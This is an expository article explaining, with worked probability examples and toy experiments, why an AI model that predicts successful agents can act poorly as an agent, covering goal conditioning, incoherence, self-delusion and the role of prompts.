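# Why language models simulating agents need careful prompting: formal accounts of the gap between predictor and policy

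## Predicting what an agent does and acting as that agent

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing until it is good at predicting how a text will continue. AI assistants, and the agents that write software or search the web for a user, start out as predictors like this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the varied methods of modern AI as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

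Users direct a language model through a prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. How well the model does a task can depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and some researchers have looked for a formal reason. An agent is any person or program that takes actions towards a goal. These researchers start from the idea that predicting what a successful agent did is a different problem from choosing actions that would bring success. If so, even a perfect predictor of agents can perform poorly when it acts as one.

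### From predicted text to chosen actions

Models handle text in tokens, units that are typically a word or a fragment of one. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens: every possible sequence gets a number for how likely it is in natural language. There are far too many sequences to list, so in practice the model works in small steps, using the chain rule of probability:

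p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The vertical bar means "given". If the first token has probability 0.1, the second has probability 0.5 given the first, and the third has probability 0.2 given both, then the three together have probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. To write a text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and draws the next from the distribution given everything so far.

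A predictor is a model that gives the probability of what comes next in sequences like those in its training data. Conditioning a distribution means restricting it to the cases where something is known or assumed. For example, the conditional probability p(A | B) is the share of cases with A among the cases with B. A prompt is a condition in this sense, because the model's output comes from the distribution over continuations of that prompt.

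Acting is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward can be any number, but most of the examples below need only a binary reward, R, which is 1 if the agent reaches its goal and 0 otherwise.

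Text generation fits this description easily. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets the reward to zero for every token before the end-of-text marker and assigns the whole reward to that marker. For agents that use tools, *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a full run of generated tokens, such as a complete tool call, as one action and includes what the agent has observed so far in the state.

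*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this mapping that a language model "already is a policy", because its next-token probabilities have the required form. This is mathematically correct, but it overlooks the difference between a policy and a prior over actions, written p(a | s). *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) separates the two, although both are functions of the same type. The prior describes how the recorded agents tend to act before a goal is introduced. The policy is what the system will actually do, and is what optimisation changes.

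*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes turning a predictive model into an agent by taking whatever action the model predicts a capable agent would take. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess this way. The method works if the model matches one grandmaster exactly and the grandmaster uses only the position on the board, because move-by-move agreement gives the same distribution over whole games. But real training data mix agents of very different skill and leave out much of what those agents knew. Douglas and colleagues argue that in most cases a model that can predict a capable expert does not yield a comparably capable agent. They attribute this to incoherence, which is choosing as if one's own later moves will be poor, and self-delusion, which is mistaking one's own choices for evidence about facts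 one never observed. Both build on a gap between predicting and acting that already appears when there is only one decision to make.

### The lottery example

In *Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents*, Raymond Douglas imagines a perfect predictor with a training set of 1,000 agents, each tasked with turning $1,000 into $10,000. Five invest carefully, exploiting a subtle but consistent market error, and all five succeed. The other 995 spend everything on lottery tickets; 950 go broke and 45 get lucky.

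| Action | Agents | Winners | Share of all agents | Share of all winners | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest carefully | 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 10% | 100% |
| Buy lottery tickets | 995 | 45 | 99.5% | 90% | 4.5% |

Suppose someone wants to make $10,000 and asks the predictor what an agent that made that much would have done. The correct answer is a 90% probability that it bought lottery tickets, because 45 of the 50 agents that made the money did. This is p(a | R), the probability of an action given success, and choosing actions from it is goal conditioning. But the person needs p(R | a), the probability of success given an action, which ranks the actions in the opposite order, with 100% for investing and about 4.5% for tickets.

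Bayes' rule, the formula for turning a conditional probability around, accounts for the difference:

p(a | R) = p(R | a) · p(a) / p(R)

Here p(R), the overall success rate, is 50 in 1,000, or 0.05. The rule gives 1 × 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1 for investing and 0.045 × 0.995 / 0.05 ≈ 0.9 for tickets. Tickets have a much lower success rate than investing, but they are 199 times as common, so they account for most of the successes. An action can therefore be typical of winners just because most people take it.

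Goal conditioning still improves the chance of success. An agent that draws its action from p(a | R) invests one time in ten and buys tickets the rest of the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.045, or about 14%. That is nearly three times the 5% of the average recorded agent, but far below the 100% it would get by always investing. Douglas observes that the perfect predictor could identify this better option, since it would output the investment strategy if prompted for the action that maximises the chance of making $10,000.

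The formula also suggests a fix, which is to divide p(a | R) by the prior p(a). Since p(R) is the same for every action, the result is proportional to p(R | a). Investing gets 0.1 / 0.005 = 20 and tickets get 0.9 / 0.995, or about 0.9. Rescaled to add up to one, these become roughly 96% and 4%. The method needs only two queries to the predictor, one with the goal and one without, however many actions there are. Douglas then tried a version of it on GPT-2, an early language model, with the task of writing out the alphabet while skipping a letter.

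Using p(R | a) to choose an action assumes that the action caused the success. In Douglas's story it did, because anyone can exploit the market error. If the five investors had instead been acting on private tips, the table would look exactly the same, but a newcomer who copied their style of investing without the tips could lose everything. The private tip would be a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the action and its outcome, and dividing by the prior does not correct for it.

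### What better prediction leaves untouched

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, makes it possible to separate this gap from ordinary prediction error. For distributions p and q it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is the average, weighted by p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order in which they are compared. In the lottery example, with natural logarithms, the divergence of p(a | R) from the prior p(a) is about 0.21, while the divergence of p(a) from p(a | R) is about 0.08.

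A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Training it amounts to reducing a KL divergence, which *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) writes as D(p ‖ π), where p is the true distribution of text and π is the model's. Here π is a predictor, although the letter usually denotes a policy. The paper treats p as the distribution defined by all the text on Earth, which developers can only approximate from a large sample. Ordinary prediction error is what remains of this divergence after training, and more data and larger models reduce it.

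Douglas's predictor is perfect, with zero divergence from the data, yet it still puts 90% on lottery tickets. Drawing more agents from the same population would not change this. Among a million agents, the winners would include about 5,000 investors and 45,000 lucky ticket buyers, so the share would again be 90%. A weaker model might by accident put less weight on tickets, in which case further training would make it a worse guide to action. Douglas and colleagues claim more generally that training a larger model on more examples of the same data cannot remove incoherence or self-delusion, since neither comes from a failure to predict the training data. Karwowski and Douglas likewise call incoherence a structural problem that better predictive accuracy does not fix.

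This matters more because prediction is improving quickly. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, a measure of prediction error on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organisation METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. On a fixed text distribution, log-perplexity is the KL divergence above plus a constant that no model can reduce. The declines are therefore real gains in the quantity that training targets, but they don't show how to turn predictions into actions.

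The argument applies only to more data of the same kind. Training on records of a different population, in which careful investors were common, would change the prior and therefore the answer. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, would do the same if it included training the model on the results of its own actions. A prompt can also change the answer without further training.

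### Whether the gap explains why prompts matter

Suppose a prompt describes the agent in enough detail that only 20 of the 1,000 fit the description, the 5 investors and 15 of the ticket buyers. Fewer than one of those 15 would be expected to win, so investors now make up about 88% of the winners who fit, up from 10% before. The prompt has changed the mixture of agents but not each action's chance of success, and an agent that takes the predicted action now mostly invests. If language models behave at all like this, careful prompting would be a way to compensate for the difference between p(a | R) and p(R | a). Douglas and colleagues suggest, as a direction for future work, that incoherence "might offer a more formal explanation" for the need for careful prompt engineering. Their own experiments used small models and two simple games.

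It is well established that prompts have greatly affected language models' performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews earlier measurements, including one by Sclar and colleagues in which formats with the same meaning could differ by up to 76 percentage points in accuracy. Cao and colleagues found a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model whose results varied slightly more across prompts than those of the 7-billion-parameter version. In Sadrieh's own tests on four models, the interaction between the phrasing and the particular example accounted for 54% of the per-example variability, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst throughout.

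Recent results suggest that newer models depend less on careful prompting for some tasks. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models answered 97–99% of questions from the US law school admission test correctly whether they were given no added prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format, though a multiple-choice exam leaves little doubt about what the task is. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. According to the same article, the material a model receives alongside a request still has a big effect on results, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives general and model-specific advice for models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2.

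The gap between predictor and policy could explain both why wording mattered so much and why it now seems to matter less for some tasks, since post-training on a model's own outputs should narrow the gap. But the largest differences in the older measurements are hard to explain this way. Sclar and colleagues varied separators, capital letters and spacing, which seem to be poor evidence about who is acting or how skilfully. Either such details reveal more about the source of a text than a human reader would guess, or much of prompt sensitivity has some other cause.

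## A three-card game: choosing as if later moves will be poor

In the lottery example each agent made a single choice, so an action's success rate depended only on the action. Most tasks take several steps, and the success rate of an early move also depends on how the agent plays the later ones. A predictor gets that rate from the recorded agents. If they usually played the later steps badly, a good first move will look bad, even to an agent that would follow it up well. Douglas and colleagues introduce this problem, predictor-policy incoherence (incoherence for short), with a card game small enough to work out by hand.

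### Random players and a cautious first card

A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always earn a reward of 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart earns 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the player does afterwards. All other sequences earn 0. The best plan is therefore to play three diamonds.

The training data come from players who pick each card at random with equal probability. On average, 800 of their games would turn out like this:

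| First card | Games | Wins | Success rate | Share of all wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 400 | 100 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heart | 400 | 200 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Only a quarter of the players who start with a diamond go on to play two more. In symbols:

p(R) = 1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/8

p(diamond | R) = (1/4 · 1/2) / (3/8) = 1/3

A goal-conditioned agent therefore starts with a diamond one time in three. After that its play is faultless. Every recorded winner who started with a diamond followed it with two more, so in the second and third rounds the conditioned probability of a diamond is 1. The agent wins whenever it starts with a diamond and half the time when it starts with a heart:

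1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3

This is much better than the random players' 3/8, but well short of 1. The agent usually avoids starting with the diamond because random players won only a quarter of the games they began that way, although the agent itself would win every such game. Douglas and colleagues conclude that simulated agents will sometimes avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row.

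In the lottery example, dividing p(a | R) by the prior put 96% of the weight on investing. In the card game, the same correction changes nothing. The prior is 1/2 for both cards, so the division gives 2/3 for the diamond and 4/3 for the heart, which rescale to the original 1/3 and 2/3. The division recovers the success rate p(R | a), which is misleading in this game. An agent that always chose the card with the higher recorded success rate would start every game with a heart and win half of them, fewer than an agent that draws its first card with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

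The loss grows with the number of good moves that the best plan needs. Suppose the game has n rounds, n diamonds pay 1, and the other rules stay the same. Then p(diamond | R) for the first card is 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ⁻²), and the results are:

| Rounds | Success rate of a first diamond, random players | Goal-conditioned chance of a first diamond | Success of the goal-conditioned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 83% |
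| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 56% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1/257 | 50% |

In a one-round game, the agent has no later moves to misjudge, but it still scores below 100% because it draws actions in proportion to their success rates instead of always taking the best one. Each extra round lowers its score further because random players become less likely to complete the row of diamonds. In the ten-round game, the agent almost never starts with a diamond, though it would complete the row every time if it did.

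Douglas and colleagues describe the cause as a confounder, the hidden policy of whoever is playing. That description fits best when the recorded players differ. If some were experts, a first diamond would also be evidence about the player's skill, and a prompt could change what the model infers about who is playing. When all the players are random, the model has nothing to infer about who is playing. Its predictions are then exactly right for every player in its data, and the error comes from applying those players' later moves to an agent that will play differently.

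### Two questions about the next move

Karwowski and Douglas trace the error to how goal conditioning favours actions that would lead to success if later choices came from the prior. An agent that keeps using the conditioned policy will make its later choices from that policy, so it needs to know which actions lead to success under it. After a first diamond in the three-card game, the success rate is 1/4 under the prior and 1 under the conditioned policy.

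Their own example is a mountain race in which a runner first chooses between a ridge and a forest. Each trail then forks. On the ridge, one branch always leads quickly to the finish and the other always ends in a chasm. Both forest branches are slower, and each reaches the finish with probability 3/4. The prior takes each branch with probability 1/2.

Under this prior the ridge succeeds half the time and the forest three quarters of the time, so goal conditioning chooses the ridge with probability

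(1/2) / (1/2 + 3/4) = 0.4

Yet a goal-conditioned runner who reaches the ridge always takes the safe branch, because nobody who took the chasm succeeded. This runner's overall success rate is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 3/4 = 85%. A runner who always took the ridge and then the safe branch would succeed every time.

To correct the first choice, Karwowski and Douglas recompute the policy from its own success rates and repeat. The last decision settles in the first pass, since nothing comes after it, and the decision before it settles in the second. A task with T decisions needs at most T passes. In the race, the first pass gives the runner who has just been described. The second pass replaces the ridge's old success rate of 1/2 with its new one of 1, so the runner now chooses the ridge with probability

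1 / (1 + 3/4) = 4/7

or about 57%. Further passes change nothing. The resulting policy is coherent, meaning that each choice responds to what the policy itself will do later.

The parameter δ controls how strongly the policy responds to success rates. The policy weights each action by its success rate raised to the power 1/δ. The runner takes the ridge 4/7 of the time (about 57%) when δ = 1, 64% when δ = 0.5, and about 95% when δ = 0.1. The table compares the ways of choosing in both games.

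| Way of choosing | First card is a diamond | Success in the card game | First trail is the ridge | Success in the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (the prior) | 50% | 38% | 50% | 63% |
| Always the best action by the prior's success rates | 0% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Goal conditioning | 33% | 67% | 40% | 85% |
| Coherent policy with δ = 1 | 67% | 83% | 57% | 89% |
| Optimal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

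In the card game, half of the goal-conditioned agent's shortfall comes from misjudging its own later moves, and the coherent policy removes that half. The other half comes from sampling actions in proportion to their probabilities.

Looking a few moves ahead and assuming random play after that may not be enough to identify the best first move. In the card game, looking two cards ahead produces a tie, because two diamonds followed by a random third card win half the time, just like a first heart. Only looking at all three cards breaks the tie. Karwowski and Douglas also construct a problem in which one depth of lookahead favours one opening and a greater depth favours another. Choosing the right depth requires knowing how long the task is.

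### How the definition of incoherence changed

The two papers measure incoherence differently. In 2024, Douglas and colleagues defined it as

κ(π) = Σₛ D( p_π(a | s, R) ‖ π(a | s) )

where D is the KL divergence, the subscript π means that actions come from the policy π, and the sum runs over all states. The formula compares a policy with the same policy after conditioning on success. It applies only to policies that give every action some probability in every state. For random play in the three-card game, the first card contributes about 0.06 to the sum and the second and third cards of the diamond sequence contribute about 0.69 each.

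Conditioning on success changes a policy whenever some of its actions work better than others, even if there are no later moves. In the one-round card game, the goal-conditioned agent plays the diamond with probability 2/3. Conditioning that policy on success raises the probability to 4/5, so its incoherence by the 2024 formula is positive (about 0.04), even though the agent has no later moves to misjudge. For a policy that uses every action, the measure is zero only if all the actions in each state are equally good, in which case the policy is already optimal. The formula therefore counts both misjudging later moves and failing to choose the best action as incoherence.

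Karwowski and Douglas published a revised definition in 2026 at AISTATS, a machine-learning and statistics conference, to separate coherence from optimality. For a task that ends in either success or failure, it amounts to

κ_δ(π) = Σₜ E[ D( π(a | sₜ) ‖ π^δ(a | sₜ) ) ]

π^δ(a | s) ∝ p_π(R | s, a)^(1/δ)

The second line is the weighting rule from the mountain race, where ∝ means "proportional to". The first line adds up, over the steps t of the task, how far the policy is from this response to its own success rates. E is an average over the states that the policy reaches. The full definition also allows rewards at every step, and other weighting rules that never give a better action less weight than a worse one.

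By the new measure with δ = 1, the goal-conditioned agent has zero incoherence in the one-round game. In the three-round game, it always succeeds after playing a diamond first and succeeds half the time after playing a heart first, so a coherent agent would play them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. It instead plays them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, which gives an incoherence of (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23. In the mountain race, its incoherence is about 0.06. The new measure also gives rarely visited states less weight than the starting state, and it covers policies that never take some actions.

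At a fixed δ, low incoherence is not a reliable sign of good play. With δ = 1, the coherent runner takes the forest trail three times in seven, because the rule calls for choosing in proportion to success. The optimal policy, which always takes the ridge, is therefore incoherent. Its incoherence score is ln(7/4), or about 0.56, far higher than the goal-conditioned runner's, even though that runner does worse. As δ approaches zero, the coherent choice approaches the ridge and this penalty disappears.

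A policy can also be coherent because its own later mistakes justify its earlier choices. Suppose a runner always takes the forest trail but would turn towards the chasm if it were ever on the ridge. For this runner the ridge has a success rate of zero, so avoiding it is the right response. The bad turn adds nothing to the measured incoherence, because the runner never reaches the fork. This policy therefore has zero incoherence for every δ, yet it succeeds only 75% of the time, less often than the incoherent goal-conditioned runner. Working backwards from the end avoids this problem because it corrects the turn on the ridge before setting the first choice.

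### Evidence from tic-tac-toe and video games

The card game and the race assume a perfect predictor. Douglas and colleagues also trained a small neural network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play against a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When they conditioned it on winning, its average score rose from 0.57 to 0.71 when it went first and from 0.33 to 0.62 when it went second. A perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe, and when it goes first it beats a random opponent almost every time. Conditioning helped a lot but left a large gap, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gap was due to incoherence, because sampling moves in proportion to their predicted probability and errors in the network's predictions would also lower the score.

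Further evidence on how often assuming random later moves leads to the wrong choice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, does very well in some environments but fails in others. To find out why, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, assembled 155 environments without chance events from Atari games, the Procgen collection of video games and simple grid worlds. For each environment, they computed how much reward every action would bring if all later actions were random. Goal conditioning with a uniform prior evaluates actions in the same way.

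Assuming random later moves is often harmless. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action that ranks first under that assumption was optimal. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). In one of the paper's examples, every correct action adds 1 to a reward that arrives only at the end. The correct action ranks first however long the task is, because later mistakes reduce the reward by the same amount whichever action comes first. The three-card game is different because one opening needs good play afterwards and the other doesn't.

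Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a measure of difficulty, the effective horizon. They start from a simple algorithm. At each step it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each sequence with m runs of random play, and averages the rewards. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

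H = minₖ ( k + log_A mₖ )

where mₖ is the smallest number of random runs that lets the algorithm find an optimal policy at least half the time. The amount of experience that the algorithm needs grows as A to the power H. For the first 50 moves of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, so the problem is much easier than its length suggests. Among the environments that PPO solved, a bound based on H had a correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed. In the mountain race, k = 1 would favour the forest given enough runs, whereas k = 2 would reveal the ridge. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to environments with chance events and again finds that PPO does best where little lookahead beyond random play is needed.

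Karwowski and Douglas take the result to mean that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when their two questions have the same answer. The result matches their questions only approximately, because Laidlaw compares random play with optimal play, while their second question is about the agent's own policy, which may be far from optimal.

The effective horizon also depends on how much search is needed to find good actions, whereas a perfect predictor doesn't need to search. Suppose exactly one long sequence of actions earns a reward. All the recorded winners played that sequence, so goal conditioning reproduces it perfectly and the resulting policy has zero incoherence. But random play almost never finds the sequence, so the effective horizon is about as long as the whole task, which is the worst case. Even a correct theory linking incoherence to the effective horizon would therefore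 not imply a perfect correlation between them.

### Tests on 140 small problems

Karwowski and Douglas ran tests on 140 randomly generated decision problems, each with two to four actions, three to six steps and at most 122 states. They compared incoherence with the estimated effective horizon and with a measure they call misalignment, which here concerns these toy problems and not whether an AI system shares human values.

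The misalignment test used equal numbers of problems with and without chance events. The effective-horizon test used only problems without chance events, because the effective horizon was hard to estimate when chance was involved. Even without chance, the researchers had to approximate it by simulation, because the upper bounds from Laidlaw's work were not tight enough.

The correlation between incoherence and misalignment depends on δ and is meaningful only near δ = 1. The policies become almost deterministic when δ is very small, with wildly varying incoherence, and almost uniform when δ is very large. Karwowski and Douglas offer this as a rough explanation and say they have no satisfactory theory of the pattern in between.

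A link that appears only for some values of δ, in small random problems, is weak evidence about language models. Random trees of choices don't resemble written text. A language model's prior comes from people who mostly write with some purpose, so later moves drawn from it should usually be far better than random. Incoherence would then be less severe than in the card game, although it could still hurt performance on a task that needs many correct steps in a row.

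For a more direct test, Karwowski and Douglas propose training Decision Transformers (sequence models that choose actions given a desired result) on a game such as chess, using a controlled set of players whose quality of play is known. Researchers could then compute exact answers to both questions and check which one the model's moves match.

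## Two boxes and a padlock: mistaking one's own choices for evidence

Unlike incoherence, which concerns moves the agent has yet to make, self-delusion concerns moves it has already made. We saw a hint of how this can happen in the version of the lottery example with private tips. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) worked out what follows when a model imitates experts who had such hidden information. They call the resulting error auto-suggestive delusion.

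### The prize-or-frog problem

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model trains on records of many such games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened, and o what was inside the opened box. The expert always opens the box with the prize, so P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise.

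As a predictor of the expert, the model is faultless. Before the expert moves, it gives each box probability 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 · 1) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0) = 1

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because this expert always finds the prize.

When the model chooses for itself, it samples a box from its own prediction, say box 1, and the choice goes into its context. The context now looks like the start of one of the expert's games, so the same calculation makes the model certain of a prize. It would have been just as certain if it had drawn box 2. But the model picked between the boxes at random, so the chance of a prize is 1/2.

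The location of the prize is a confounder. In the records it determines both which box the expert opens and what is inside, but it has no influence on the model's coin flip. Causal theory marks this difference by writing do(a) for an intervention, an action set from outside, which is no evidence about the usual causes of such actions. Treating the choice as an intervention gives

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

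P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2

The general formulas, which also take the outcome into account, differ in a single term:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula drops P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have acted this way. Both formulas keep P(o | θ, a), so an agent can still learn from the effects of its actions. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly implies that the prize is in box 2, while the first gives 0/0 because no expert in the records ever found a frog.

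Which of the two formulas is right depends on what causes what, and the records don't show that. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box determined where the prize was, the model would be right to predict a prize in whichever box it chose.

### A bandit with five arms

In the box game, one look inside is enough to correct the delusion, but when outcomes are noisy, it can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues show this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, or arms. They use five arms. The best pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The recorded expert knows which arm is best and picks it with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1.

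The table shows how a single pull changes the odds that the pulled arm is the best one, compared with any particular other arm.

| Result of the pull | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Win | × 18 | × 3 |
| Loss | × 2 | ÷ 3 |

The figures in the middle column are six times those on the right because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best (0.6 against 0.1). For an agent that conditions on its own choices, even a losing pull therefore counts in favour of the arm. A bad arm wins about once in four pulls. One win and three losses should divide the odds that the arm is the best by 9, but this agent multiplies them by 144.

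The published illustration shows three runs of twenty rounds for each method. One of the three agents that conditioned on their own actions settled on the best arm. The other two spent most of their rounds on bad arms, and one of them pulled the same bad arm 19 times out of 20. All three agents that treated their actions as interventions tried several arms and ended up mostly on the best one. An expert with a 60% hit rate would rarely produce such uniform runs, so the published sequences seem to follow a sharper rule than the stated one. The direction of the effect still follows from the arithmetic.

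An agent that samples its actions while treating its past actions as interventions is effectively doing Thompson sampling, an established method for bandit problems. It draws a guess about θ from its current beliefs and acts as an expert who believed that guess would. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

### The same argument for dialogue

In a conversation with a language model, actions and observations are both words. Suppose the user writes x₁, the model replies x₂, and the user writes x₃. Let θ be whatever the writers of the training text knew or intended but did not write down. A pure predictor continues the conversation using

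P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The third factor should drop out, because the model wrote x₂ without access to θ. But x₂ enters the context as ordinary tokens, and nothing in plain prediction makes the model treat them differently from the user's. Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has told it the menu has tacos instead.

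Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose the guess had a 5% chance of being right, while people who name a paper's author in the training text are right 95% of the time. Once "Maxwell" is in the context, a predictor that treats it as a person's statement continues as if the name were 95% likely to be right. The next sentences may then describe Maxwell's other work.

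The size of the error depends on the rest of the context. If the user's words already make θ clear, the extra factor changes little. Ortega and colleagues expect large errors when the other evidence is weak or ambiguous and the model can't gather more.

Chat systems mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's, so with suitable training a model could in principle learn to treat its own turns as interventions. Ortega and colleagues recommend thinking of a token x and its intervened version do(x) as different symbols. With three binary tokens, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64.

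### Teaching with an expert who knows the answer

They propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do, then draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals the action they would have taken. The penalty is −log P(ā), where ā is the expert's action, but the game continues from the model's action. The model learns to predict observations in the ordinary way, by comparing its predictions with what happened.

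In a two-round version of the box game, the model might open box 1 and find the frog. The expert would then advise opening box 2, so the model learns what to do after a mistake that no expert would make. Because the model's actions in training never depend on θ, they carry no information about it, and the model learns to treat them as interventions.

The method needs a live expert, because if the model's action differs from the one in a fixed record, that record doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another record that starts with the model's action doesn't help, since θ may be different there. More data can't solve this, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues left learning from records alone as an open problem.

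Developers now use a similar arrangement, called on-policy self-distillation, to train language models to reason. A single model serves as both teacher and student (*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, 2026). The teacher sees extra information, such as a reference solution, and evaluates text that the student wrote without it. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and this extra information recovered a correct answer from 77% of the student's failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student.

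The student can't copy a teacher whose choices depend on a solution the student can't see. The same paper proves that, under the usual training objective, the student does best by matching the teacher's behaviour averaged over the possible solutions. Counterfactual teaching has the same target, which is often a poor way to act. In the box game, the average of the two experts is a coin flip, even if the player could look inside the boxes without penalty, because an expert who already knows the answer never looks. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, calls this an imitation gap. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports that such training can suppress a model's habit of checking and correcting its work, and the imitation gap may be the reason.

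### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested further training on the model's own games, a remedy that needs no expert. Their padlock has 15 two-way switches, which start in random positions, and it opens when the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they open the lock in at most 15 moves. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on these games. It could learn the ten fixed digits but had no way to predict the other five.

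Since an expert flips only switches that are in the wrong position, the model learned to predict that the lock opens once the expert has finished flipping. It made the same prediction after flipping switches itself, even though it had only guessed which ones to flip. The researchers measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probabilities of seeing the success token next and the true probabilities. They then fine-tuned the model on games it had played, relabelling those in which the lock stayed shut as failures.

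| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only, from scratch | not reported | 0.05% |

A model that was certain of success when the true chance was 1/4 would score ln 4, or 1.3863, on this measure. Fine-tuning cut the model's score by a factor of about eight, so its predictions of success became much more accurate, but its play hardly improved. The percentages match 1,667 and 1,746 wins in 10,240 games, and if that was the number of games, the difference could be due to chance.

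A simple calculation suggests why. With the ten fixed switches set correctly, a player who flips each of the other five once tries 6 of the 32 possible settings and so opens the lock 18.75% of the time. Both versions of the model were already close to this rate. To do much better, a player has to keep trying new settings, and covering all 32 takes 31 flips. Removing the delusion gives an agent a reason to keep trying, but the agent still has to learn to do it.

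Almost all of the model's ability came from the expert games. The model trained from scratch for 4,000 steps, the same total as the other model's two stages combined, almost never opened the lock.

### Putting the hidden facts in the prompt

If θ is in the context, the delusion disappears:

P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a))

The expert's action is evidence only about θ, so it adds nothing once θ is known. If the prompt identifies the box with the prize, the model opens that box and correctly predicts a prize. The padlock model would likewise need the last five digits in its prompt. This is a formal reason for the familiar advice to include in the prompt the background that a knowledgeable writer would have had.

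Suppose the prompt contains a tip that is right 90% of the time. A model that imitates the expert opens the suggested box with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so it finds the prize with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. That is much better than the 0.5 it would get without the tip, but if the model conditions on its choice, it still predicts a prize with certainty.

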